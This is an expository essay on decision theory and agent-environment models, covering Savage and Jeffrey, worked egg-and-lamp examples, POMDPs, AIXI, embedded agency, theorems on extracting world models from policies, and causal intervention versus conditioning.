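# Agent-environment models in decision theory and what they leave out

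## Decision problems, agents and environments

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The agent may be a person, a company or a machine, as long as it has options, beliefs about the world and preferences over outcomes. Much of the formal work, especially in computer science, pairs the agent with an environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, which sends observations back, and the exchange repeats.

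Agent-environment models make it possible to define exactly what it means to learn, plan or do well. They assume that a boundary separates the agent from everything else, that influence crosses this boundary only through fixed channels, and that the agent is not part of the world it has to understand. No person or computer meets these conditions exactly, though for many purposes the mismatch hardly matters. The assumptions are older than models in which an agent repeatedly acts and observes, and they are easiest to see in the standard model of a single choice.

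### A single choice

The statistician Leonard Savage gave that model its best-known form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972), first published in 1954. He starts from states and outcomes. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an outcome is anything that may happen to the person choosing. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state, so two acts with the same outcome in every state count as one act.

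In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The table below gives Savage's acts and outcomes. The numbers in brackets are invented utilities, which measure how much the cook wants each outcome.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs lost (0) |
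| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost (6) | five-egg omelet (8) |

The expected utility of an act a is the average of its utilities, with each state s weighted by its probability:

U(a) = Σ_s P(s) · u(a(s))

If the cook thinks the egg is 80 per cent likely to be good, the bowl scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0, the saucer 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6, and throwing the egg away 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4, so she should use the saucer. The bowl is the best choice above 87.5 per cent, and throwing the egg away unopened is best below 25 per cent.

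Savage derived such numbers from a person's preferences instead of assuming that people carry them in their heads. He proved that if her preferences among acts obey certain axioms (one is that they are never circular), then all of them agree with expected utility under exactly one assignment of probabilities to states and a utility scale that is fixed except for its zero and unit. This lets us infer her beliefs from her bets. If she would rather stake a prize on the egg being good than on it being rotten, she must think it is more likely to be good.

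The proof requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including functions that nobody could carry out. The omelet table has two states and six outcomes, which makes 36 functions, and the cook can perform only three of them. One of the others delivers "five-egg omelet, one good egg lost" in the state where the egg is rotten, which is a contradiction.

The formula also assumes that the choice does not affect the states, since each state has one probability, P(s), which is the same in every row of the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows how easily a modeller can break this assumption, using the case of a smoker who wonders whether to quit. To add numbers to the example, suppose she values a long life at 10, a short one at 0 and the pleasure of smoking at 1. If the states are "long life" and "short life", smoking comes out exactly 1 ahead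 of quitting, whatever probability she gives to a long life. This result is absurd if she believes that smoking shortens lives.

Choosing states that describe how her body would react to cigarettes fixes the problem. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that she will live long either way, a 0.2 chance that she will live long only if she quits, and a 0.2 chance that she will die early regardless. Smoking then scores 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 1 = 7.0, and quitting scores 0.8 × 10 = 8.0. This answer is sensible, but the modeller had to know beforehand which states the smoker considers independent of her acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is already substantial information about her beliefs, which Savage's method was supposed to derive from her preferences.

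### Acts as propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the division between acts and states. In his framework, which he published in 1965 and which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied with its main theorem, beliefs and desires both attach to propositions. "It will rain tomorrow" is a proposition, and so is "I quit smoking". The second differs only in that the agent can make it true. The desirability of a proposition A is an average over the different ways A_1, A_2, … in which it could be true:

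Des(A) = Σ_i P(A_i | A) · Des(A_i)

The bar means "given", so the weights are now conditional on the act, and the smoker can describe her problem as she sees it, in terms of long and short lives. The chance of a long life is 0.6 given that she smokes and 0.8 given that she quits, which gives scores of 7.0 and 8.0. Savage's framework cannot express this calculation because it contains no probabilities of states conditional on acts, as Skyrms (1990) points out in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. Jeffrey's formula has a different difficulty, because P(A_i | A) measures what the act is a sign of, which may differ from what the act causes. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree over which should guide a choice.

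In *Decision*, Jeffrey describes the merging of choices and states of nature as "a naturalistic view of the decision-maker". Each point in the space of possibilities specifies both what the agent does and how the rest of the world is. In Savage's framework, the agent chooses a row of the decision table but is not herself represented in it. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which compares the two frameworks, calls Savage's "very dualistic" because the agent never assigns a probability to "I choose this act". The essay favors Jeffrey's framework because it can represent whatever the agent believes about herself and never forces her to rank things she considers impossible.

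In exchange, Jeffrey's approach determines beliefs less precisely than Savage's. Under Bolker's theorem, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. The agent's position is also odd, because she views her own options as an outside observer might, as propositions that may or may not turn out true.

Some philosophers think that an agent who is still deciding cannot assign probabilities to her own possible acts. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the difficulty to Frank Ramsey's 1926 proposal to measure belief by willingness to bet. Suppose somebody offers five pounds if the cook breaks the egg into the bowl. To an onlooker, this is a bet on the cook's behaviour, and the price he would pay for it shows how likely he thinks the act is. To the cook, it is a bribe, so her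 response shows what she wants and not what she expects herself to do.

Liu and Price nonetheless regard much of the dispute as verbal. A modeller can always supply the missing probabilities by adding another source of predictions, such as a digital assistant that forecasts its owner's behaviour. That seems right, but the modeller still has to make a substantive decision about whether to treat the agent's own choice as one of the facts the model describes.

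### From one choice to many

If the sixth egg ruins the omelet, the cook has to find another breakfast. Savage handled such later choices by including them in the acts. In the table, "break into bowl" becomes "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", and every other fallback gets its own row. Each act is then a whole plan that the person chooses once, so the theory no longer represents time. Savage acknowledged that choosing a single policy for the rest of one's life would be "utterly ridiculous", and that even a game of chess is far too complicated to plan this way.

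Reducing a sequence of choices to a table of plans can also hide the possibility that the agent's preferences will change along the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the example of Homer's Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the sirens. His preferred plan is to sail past unrestrained, hear the song and continue home. He could start on that plan, but he predicts that once he hears the sirens he will want to stay with them for ever, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast. A table of plans treats the later choice as already settled, whereas a tree of successive choices shows it as a separate point at which Ulysses may want something else.

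The loop of action and observation represents each step separately. At step t, the agent sends an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, consisting of an observation o_t and, in many models, a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The agent adds the action and percept to its history h, the record of all actions and percepts so far, and chooses again. Its policy π is the rule for choosing an action after every possible history. The environment μ is everything in the model other than the agent, and the percepts it returns may also depend on the whole history.

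A household thermostat is about the simplest agent that fits the model. Its observations are temperature readings and its actions are "heating on" and "heating off". Suppose it turns the heating on below 19 degrees, turns it off above 21, and in between leaves the heating as it is. What it does at 20 degrees then depends on its last action, which is why a policy has to take in the history as well as the latest observation. The boiler, the walls, the weather and the person who opens the window are all part of the environment.

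A chess program chooses among legal moves and observes its opponent's replies. Its reward might be 0 until the game ends, then 1 for a win and 1/2 for a draw. The environment includes the board, the rules and the opponent. The model has no separate category for other minds, so a grandmaster and a book of prepared replies are both sources of observations.

The agent-environment loop can be written as a table like Savage's, with policies as rows and possible environments as columns. Each cell holds the history that the policy and environment would produce together, or a range of histories where chance plays a part. An agent that does not know which environment it faces can give each one a probability and pick the policy with the highest expected total reward. The requirement that caused trouble for the smoker still applies, so which environment is the real one must not depend on the policy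 chosen.

### What a model may leave out

Every model leaves out some features of its subject to focus on others. Savage gave an exact account of one way to do this. Someone who cares only about the single brown egg in a dozen can use a world with two states, rotten and good. A world that specifies which of the twelve eggs are rotten has 2^12 = 4,096 states, and the brown egg is rotten in 2,048 of them. The smaller world combines those 2,048 states into one without ruling any of them out.

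This is harmless as long as the neglected differences would not change the ranking of the acts. The colour of the sixth egg's shell, for example, can safely be left out of the omelet problem. But the table above also assumes that one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, and doubt about that can change the ranking. If the cook thinks the chances are even, and would enjoy an omelet with a rotten egg just as much if it were not spoiled, the bowl scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.0 and beats the saucer's 8.6. By her own beliefs, the simpler table therefore led to the wrong act. Savage's remedy is to split the two states into four, one for each combination of whether the sixth egg is rotten and whether one rotten egg spoils the omelet.

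Savage had no general rule for deciding how small a world may be, and doubted that there was anything to go on beyond judgement and experience. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Binmore (2017) complains that later Bayesians, who follow Savage in treating beliefs as probabilities, have dropped the restriction to small worlds and apply his theory everywhere.

Adding states to a model does not help when the model leaves out the agent itself. For example, a thermostat's circuits give off a little heat. This usually does not matter, but a badly designed thermostat may warm its own sensor, measure the room as hotter than it is and leave the house too cold. The agent-environment loop cannot represent this effect, because the heat comes from the thermostat's internal workings and not from any action it sends.

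A model of a chess program can leave out the computer it runs on, unless the opponent gets a copy of the program and tests replies against it in advance. Such models also leave out thinking. Savage concedes that his idealised person cannot be uncertain about any mathematical question that logic could settle, such as a remote digit of π. The best move in a chess position is one of these questions, and a chess program uses all its computation trying to answer it.

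### Alexei and Emmy

Models that place the agent outside its environment, and connect the two only through a fixed set of actions and observations, are called "dualistic" or "Cartesian", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* contrasts them with humans, whose environment can also affect them without going through such an interface. Eating certain mushrooms changes how a person thinks, and an anvil landing on someone's head destroys the brain that would have received the pain signal.

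*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the standard survey of the subject, uses a character to illustrate each of the two cases. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he is clever enough to hold in his head a complete model of every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, since he is not in the game. The mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which plans by expected reward over all computable environments. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so it could not exist inside any of the worlds it considers.

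Emmy lives in the world she is trying to affect, with no controller or screen between her and it. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a full description of it. She can examine and alter her own workings, and she is made of the same kind of stuff as everything around her. Alexei can try different inputs to the game, at least in imagination, and compare the results, but Emmy will take only one action, and which action she takes is itself a fact about the world that contains her. Demski and Garrabrant consider it an open question what it means for her to choose the best of several actions.

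They sort the difficulties into four areas of research. In *Embedded Agency*, a short reference entry, Pace and Noosphere89 caution that embedded agency is not yet a fully formalised programme, and the areas are best read as clusters of unsolved problems.

The first cluster is decision theory. Ordinary optimisation takes a function from actions to rewards and finds the action with the highest value, but Emmy has no such function. Suppose she can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the ten. The probability that she takes the five is then zero. A formula like Jeffrey's uses probabilities conditional on taking the five, which would require her to divide by zero, so she cannot work out why the five would have been worse.

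Demski and Garrabrant use the term "embedded world-models" for the problem of how an agent can reason about a world too large for it to represent. The usual Bayesian method starts with a set of complete hypotheses and discards those that conflict with observation. Emmy cannot hold even one complete hypothesis, so her set never includes the true one, and many of the method's theoretical guarantees fail. She may also discover that the concepts she used to define her goals don't correspond to anything in a better theory of the world.

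Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a successor more intelligent than itself. The first agent has full control over what it builds, but the successor can then outthink it. The first agent therefore needs a reason to trust reasoning it cannot follow, and the successor has to work out and respect the goals of a less capable and inconsistent predecessor. An agent that improves itself faces much the same problem.

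Subsystem alignment is about conflict within a single agent. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a part of itself to make money, and that part may recommend plans that do so by ruining the world. Such parts can also arise by accident, when an agent searches a very large range of possible solutions and finds one that pursues aims of its own.

Demski and Garrabrant insist that these are aspects of one problem. For instance, a world much larger than the agent has room for copies of it. If Emmy and a distant duplicate run the same program on the same experiences, they will do the same thing, and we can't explain the match by listing the signals that pass in and out of Emmy's body.

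## Agents and environments as functions of a shared history

Alexei's position, with a screen and a controller between him and the game, can be described exactly in mathematical terms. The agent and the environment are each a function that takes the record of everything that has passed between them and returns probabilities for what it will send next.

### The interface

The definition starts with two finite sets, the possible actions A and the possible observations O. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this pair the interface and require each set to have at least two members. An agent with only one possible action would have nothing to decide, and one with only one possible observation would have nothing to learn from. The sets can be very large. In an example from *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal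 Policies* (2023), the actions are all the messages a language model can send, and the observations are all the messages its user can send.

The history after t steps is h_t = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … a_t e_t, where each percept e_t includes a reward r_t, and h_0 is empty. In some formulations the environment moves first, which changes only the notation.

The policy π gives the probability π(a | h) that the agent takes action a after history h. The environment μ gives the probability μ(e | h, a) that percept e follows when the agent takes action a after history h. An environment can therefore respond to something the agent did a thousand steps ago. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, multiply these terms to get the probability of a complete history:

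P(h_m) = π(a_1) · μ(e_1 | a_1) · π(a_2 | h_1) · μ(e_2 | h_1, a_2) · … · π(a_m | h_{m−1}) · μ(e_m | h_{m−1}, a_m)

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) explains that the product separates into the agent's part, which contains all the π terms, and the environment's part, which contains all the μ terms. The environment's part specifies how likely the percepts are if the agent takes certain actions, but not how likely the actions are. It is therefore not a probability distribution over histories, a point that *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) makes explicitly.

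The two functions have the same form, so swapping the sets A and O turns every agent into an environment and vice versa, as Abel and colleagues observe. The same symmetry appeared earlier in cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described "machines with input", whose next state depends on their present state and on a signal from outside, and coupled them so that each machine's output fed the other. The two sides became unequal in operations research. In the decision processes that Richard Bellman studied in the 1950s, one side chooses its moves to maximise a reward and the other follows fixed probabilities. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig later organised their standard textbook on artificial intelligence around agents that perceive and act. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal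 Artificial Intelligence*, says this agent perspective has brought some order to the field's many problems, but calls it a framework and not yet a theory of intelligence.

### The value of a policy

The value of a policy in an environment is the expected total reward, an average over all the histories the two could produce:

V(π, μ) = Σ_h P(h) · (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m)

If the interaction never ends, this sum may be infinite. The usual remedies are to multiply the reward at step t by γ^(t−1), where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, or to use the average reward per step.

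Savage's cook becomes a two-step example if she can hold the sixth egg up to a lamp before deciding what to do with it, for a reward of −0.1. Her actions are "lamp", "bowl", "saucer" and "throw away". After "lamp", the environment returns "clear" with probability 0.8 and "cloudy" with probability 0.2. A clear egg is good with probability 0.95, and a cloudy one with probability 0.2. The rewards for the outcomes are the utilities from the earlier table, and once the egg is dealt with, further actions earn nothing.

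Consider the policy of using the lamp first, then breaking a clear egg into the bowl and throwing a cloudy one away. The policy is deterministic, so all its π terms equal 1 and only the environment's terms matter. Four histories are possible:

| First percept | Second action | Second percept | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear (−0.1) | bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 9.9 |
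| clear (−0.1) | bowl | no omelet (0) | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | −0.1 |
| cloudy (−0.1) | throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost (6) | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 5.9 |
| cloudy (−0.1) | throw away | five-egg omelet (8) | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 7.9 |

The value is 0.76 × 9.9 + 0.04 × (−0.1) + 0.04 × 5.9 + 0.16 × 7.9 = 9.02. (Since the reward is part of the percept, this cook finds out whether the egg she threw away was good, which a real cook would not.)

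To check that no policy does better, we work backwards from the second step. After "clear", the bowl is worth 9.5, the saucer 8.9 and throwing the egg away 6.1. After "cloudy", the figures are 2.0, 7.4 and 7.6. Using the lamp and then choosing the best action is therefore worth 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 7.6 − 0.1 = 9.02, while acting without the lamp is worth at most 8.6, from the saucer. Tossing a coin to choose between the lamp and the saucer does not help either, because it gives the average of the two values, 8.81. Ryabko and Hutter consider only deterministic policies because some deterministic policy always achieves the highest value.

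A complete policy also covers histories that it never leads to. The cook's policy has to specify what she would do after breaking the egg straight into the bowl, even though she is certain not to break it there. What the policy specifies for such histories has no effect on her value.

### Visible and hidden states

Many applications use a simpler environment, the Markov decision process. Here the agent observes the complete state s of the environment, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action, with probability P(s' | s, a). Backgammon against an opponent with fixed habits is an example, because the board position and the dice contain everything relevant to what happens next. In the general model, a Markov decision process is an environment μ whose next output depends only on the latest observation and action in the history.

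In a partially observable Markov decision process, the states follow the same kind of rule, but the agent sees only an observation o, which has probability Z(o | s) in state s. The cook's problem is of this kind, and the hidden state is the egg's condition. Suppose 80 per cent of eggs are good, and the lamp shows "clear" for 95 per cent of good eggs and 20 per cent of rotten ones. The chance of "clear" is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the chance that a clear egg is good is 0.76 / 0.8 = 0.95, which are the figures the example took as given.

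The general calculation has the same structure. The history determines a belief b(s), the probability of each hidden state given everything so far, and the belief determines the environment function:

μ(o | h, a) = Σ_s b(s) · Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) · Z(o | s')

The latest observation may not be enough to determine the belief. If the cook uses the lamp twice and sees "clear" and then "cloudy", with independent errors, the egg is good with probability 0.038 / 0.070, or about 0.54. If she looks once and sees "cloudy", the probability is 0.2. Her latest observation is "cloudy" in both cases, but she should use the saucer in the first and throw the egg away in the second. The belief contains all she needs from the past, and this holds for optimal control in any partially observable Markov decision process, as Nayebi (2026) recounts in *What Capable Agents Must Know*.

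Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives an example in which a deterministic policy fails if it ignores the past. Two states look identical, and to reach a third the agent must take one action in the first state and a different action in the second. A deterministic policy that considers only the latest observation repeats the same action and never reaches the third state. A policy that chooses at random is certain to reach it eventually, and one that remembers its last action can take the two actions in order. The rule that deterministic policies suffice therefore applies only when they have access to the history.

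The general model covers more than these finite-state special cases. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* that it can express the same problems as a partially observable process with infinitely many states. Treating the entire history as the state turns any environment into a Markov decision process, but then no state occurs twice, so the agent cannot learn from revisiting one.

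### AIXI

An agent that knows μ can calculate the best policy, but one that doesn't needs a single policy that does well in many possible environments, and such a policy may not exist. Suppose the agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it. In one possible environment, the left door leads to lasting reward and the right door to nothing, and in another the reverse is true. No policy gets the best result in both. Ryabko and Hutter trace the difficulty of learning to traps like this, and they proved that for any countable class of environments in which the agent can always make up for past mistakes quickly enough, a single policy achieves the best long-run average reward in every environment in the class.

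AIXI needs no such guarantee, because it maximises an average over environments. Hutter defines its action at step t in one line:

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that represents a possible environment by taking in actions and printing percepts. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The condition under the last sum limits it to programs that print exactly the percepts received so far, followed by the future percepts under consideration.

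ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, so each additional bit halves its weight. If the only two programs that fit the past have 10 and 12 bits, the shorter has four times the weight of the longer, which amounts to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The formula leaves the weights unnormalised, since dividing them all by the same number would not change which action comes out best.

The bracket contains the rewards from now until step m, the end of AIXI's lifetime. The alternating max and Σ extend the cook's backward calculation to a longer period. AIXI finds the best last action for every possible history, averages over the percepts that might come before it, finds the best action before those, and so on back to the present. The outermost operation is argmax, which returns the best action rather than its value.

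AIXI learns by dropping programs from the sum as soon as their output disagrees with what happened, and it has no separate learning procedure. The programs are deterministic, but mixtures of them can represent noisy environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the same agent as the policy that maximises expected reward in a weighted mixture of environments. Each environment ν has weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of its shortest description.

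Hutter calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem because the formula determines every action once the interface, the lifetime and a reasonable U are fixed. He also says it is more a definition than an algorithm. AIXI is only limit-computable, meaning a computer could produce a series of guesses at the right action that eventually stops changing, but could not in general tell when it had stopped. Approximations can run on real computers, and one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

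### What goes on inside

Treating the agent as a function leaves out how it arrives at its actions. Two programs that give the same action probabilities after every history are the same agent by this definition, even if one plans ahead and the other looks up its moves in a table. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes the agent function, "an entirely abstract entity", from the program that implements it.

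An agent's value in an environment μ depends only on how it acts on the histories it can reach there. Abel and colleagues call a history realisable if a given agent and environment can produce it with positive probability. If two agents act alike on every history they can realise in μ, they produce the same distribution over histories and so have the same value in μ, even if they would act differently on other histories.

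The model also leaves out the environment's inner workings. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) points out that these can be arbitrarily complex, but a designer can think of the environment as drawing each observation from a probability distribution.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that operates a phone. The model receives screenshots and an instruction, and its actions include clicking and dragging. At each step it generates text, which may contain reasoning, and a separate routine extracts the command for the phone. Only the command counts as an action, so the formalism does not distinguish this model from one that issues the same commands after every history but reasons differently or not at all.

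Describing an agent as a function from histories to actions leaves out how it chooses those actions. This omission is harmless, and even an advantage, for comparing very different systems by their results. It is a drawback for predicting what an agent seen only in familiar situations would do in new ones. Two agents may both have perfect records so far, though one uses a general method and the other a lookup table that will soon have no entry for the situation it faces.

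### Reading a world model off a policy

A policy can nonetheless reveal much about what an agent has learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if a policy is good enough at a wide range of goals, anyone who can query it can estimate its environment's transition probabilities, P(s' | s, a). "World model" here means that estimate, though the term remains loosely defined, as Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*.

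The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without a fixed reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities do not change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an extra input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The policy must achieve every goal up to depth n with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability of success, where δ is the failure rate. Then the policy determines an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

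|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, we offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's attempt to open a stiff door succeeds with probability 0.3, and we want to recover this number. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can start by moving left and then succeed at most k times in ten attempts, or start by moving right and then succeed more than k times. Its first move shows which bet it has taken.

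The chance of at most two successes is 38 per cent, and the chance of at most three is 65 per cent. A competent robot therefore moves right when k is 0, 1 or 2, and left when k is 3 or more. The switch at 3 gives an estimate of 3/10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 must still switch at the same point, because taking the worse bet would always reduce its chance of success by more than a fifth.

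Ten attempts correspond to a goal of depth 21, for which the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.16. With a thousand attempts, the bound falls to about 0.016. The guarantee improves with depth because reliably achieving goals that involve many attempts requires more precise knowledge of the door than a single attempt does.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Nayebi has since proved a version of the theorem that assumes only good average performance on the bets and allows randomised policies.

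The theorem does not depend on what goes on inside the agent. It shows that the policy encodes the information in a world model, but Richens and colleagues state that it does not show whether the agent uses this information to plan. Both a planner and an enormous table of correct answers would satisfy it. Their conclusion that there is no "model-free" path to general agents is therefore about what an agent must learn, not how it must be built.

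The method also relies on much more of the policy than one run would reveal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) explains that one extracts the world model by querying the policy with different goals. If we treat the goal as part of the first observation, most of these queries concern histories that the agent may never meet. Two agents that act alike on every history they reach could still differ on these queries, and we could extract a good world model from one and a useless one from the other.

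A policy for a single goal reveals far less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an observer who starts with no information about the transition probabilities and then learns which policy is optimal for one reward function. With N states and M actions, there are M^N deterministic policies that depend only on the state. Each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is optimal provides exactly N log₂ M bits. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities.

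Agents that care only about the next step need no world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal policy for such goals gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities, because it only has to pick the best action, not estimate how likely that action is to work. They also criticise a well-known precursor, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ashby (1970), which is supposed to show that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. On their reading, the theorem shows only that the best controller is deterministic under certain strong assumptions, and even a controller that always does the same thing is deterministic.

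The demand for competence at every goal is hard to meet. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a deterministic policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and is suboptimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it does worse on some sufficiently deep goal. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies up to a fixed depth n, but it means that one cannot count on raising n to make the model arbitrarily accurate. The paper instead assesses one transition at a time, so that an agent's ignorance of one part of its environment does not invalidate the guarantee for another. The estimate of a transition's probability comes from the policy alone, but certifying it requires knowing the true probability.

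Nayebi points out that different hidden mechanisms can produce identical observations, so good performance cannot in general show which mechanism produced them. But to do well on a given set of predictions, an agent does need a memory that separates histories with clearly different implications for those predictions. For example, the cook must remember whether she saw "clear" before "cloudy", because it changes the odds that the egg is good.

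Cifuentes appears to reach the opposite conclusion, since he extends the original theorem to partially observable environments, for failure rates below one half. His result differs because his goals refer directly to the hidden states. An agent can achieve such a goal without ever finding out that it has, and choosing between bets on those states requires knowing the hidden probabilities. If the goals refer only to observations, the agent does not necessarily need this knowledge. For example, in a world where every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about how the states change.

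## Why observations are evidence and actions are not

An ordinary conditional probability, such as the chance of rain given a cloudy sky, comes from a joint distribution that also gives the probability of a cloudy sky. The environment function μ(e | h, a) is written in a similar way but gives no probabilities for actions. It is a collection of separate distributions over percepts, one for each action, and the agent's action selects which one applies. When the cook chooses the lamp, she selects the distribution that gives "clear" 0.8 and "cloudy" 0.2. She learns something about the egg from seeing "clear", but not from choosing the lamp.

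*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) points out that standard practice in control theory and reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, is to keep the agent outside the probabilistic model. The agent's actions are then labels for distributions instead of random events. This amounts to an assumption about causes, which a causal graph makes explicit.

### Conditioning and intervening

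A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. Every variable has a probability given its direct causes, and the product of these probabilities is the joint distribution. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both the rain and the use of a lawn sprinkler, and the rain and the sprinkler both affect how slippery the pavement is:

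P(season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(rain | season) · P(slippery | sprinkler, rain)

Suppose the dry and wet seasons are equally long. In the dry season, the sprinkler is on for 80 per cent of days and it rains on 10 per cent. In the wet season, the sprinkler is on for 20 per cent of days and it rains on 70 per cent. A visitor who sees the sprinkler running should assign probability 0.8 to the dry season, so the chance of rain is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. She is conditioning on what she observed. If she turns the sprinkler on herself without knowing the season, the two seasons remain equally likely, and the chance of rain is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.40. Turning it on herself is an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(on).

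To calculate the effect of an intervention, we delete the factor for the variable we set, here P(sprinkler | season), and keep the others unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrow from the season to the sprinkler. The sprinkler still makes the pavement slippery, but it no longer carries information about the season.

We cannot tell from records of past days which factor to delete. A graph with an arrow from slippery pavement to rain could match the same records, and we could use it to predict rain from the state of the pavement. But it would also imply that hosing down the pavement makes rain more likely.

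The table below gives the graph for the agent-environment model. Here s stands for the hidden state, which for simplicity does not change.

| Variable | Direct causes |
|---|---|
| Hidden state s | none in the model |
| Action a_t | earlier actions and percepts |
| Percept e_t | s, earlier actions and percepts, and a_t |

The hidden state has no arrow to the action, so it can influence the agent only through percepts. Within the agent, only the action has an arrow to the environment.

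The hidden state can still influence actions indirectly. Suppose the cook follows her best policy, breaking a clear egg into the bowl and throwing a cloudy one away. An onlooker who knows this policy but cannot see the lamp should raise his probability that the egg is good from 0.8 to 0.95 when she uses the bowl. If somebody had forced her to use the bowl, he should have stayed at 0.8. The cook herself had already reached 0.95 when she saw "clear", so using the bowl gives her no further evidence.

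The algebra gives the same result. The probability of a hidden state after a history is proportional to its prior probability times all the π terms and all the μ terms. The π terms depend only on what the agent has seen, so they are the same for every hidden state and cancel out:

P(s | h_t) ∝ P(s) · μ_s(e_1 | a_1) · … · μ_s(e_t | h_{t−1}, a_t)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and μ_s is the environment function when the hidden state is s. So in the standard model, an agent that knows its history reaches the same beliefs whether it conditions on its own actions or treats them as interventions.

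### The prize-or-frog problem

The two methods give different results when a model describes the actions of someone who knew more than the agent does. Ortega and colleagues' smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and we build a model from records of many such games. Let s be the number of the box with the prize, a the number of the box opened and o what is inside the opened box.

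The model works well for predicting the expert. Before he moves, it gives each box probability 1/2. If he opens box 1, the prize must be there:

P(s = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

Suppose an agent uses the model to imitate him, without knowing where the prize is. The model still gives each box probability 1/2, so the agent picks one at random, say box 1. If it then conditions on a = 1, the same calculation makes it certain that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion.

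Treating the guess as an intervention removes the factor P(a | s), which described how the expert chose. The location of the prize keeps its prior probability, and the chance of finding it is

P(o = prize | do(a = 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

Opening the box then shows whether the guess was right. The agent can learn from the results of its action, but not from having taken it.

The error comes from using the expert's P(a | s) for an action that the expert did not choose, not from Bayes' rule. If the agent had an accurate model of its own guessing, P(a | s) would be 1/2 wherever the prize was, and conditioning would also leave the probability at 1/2.

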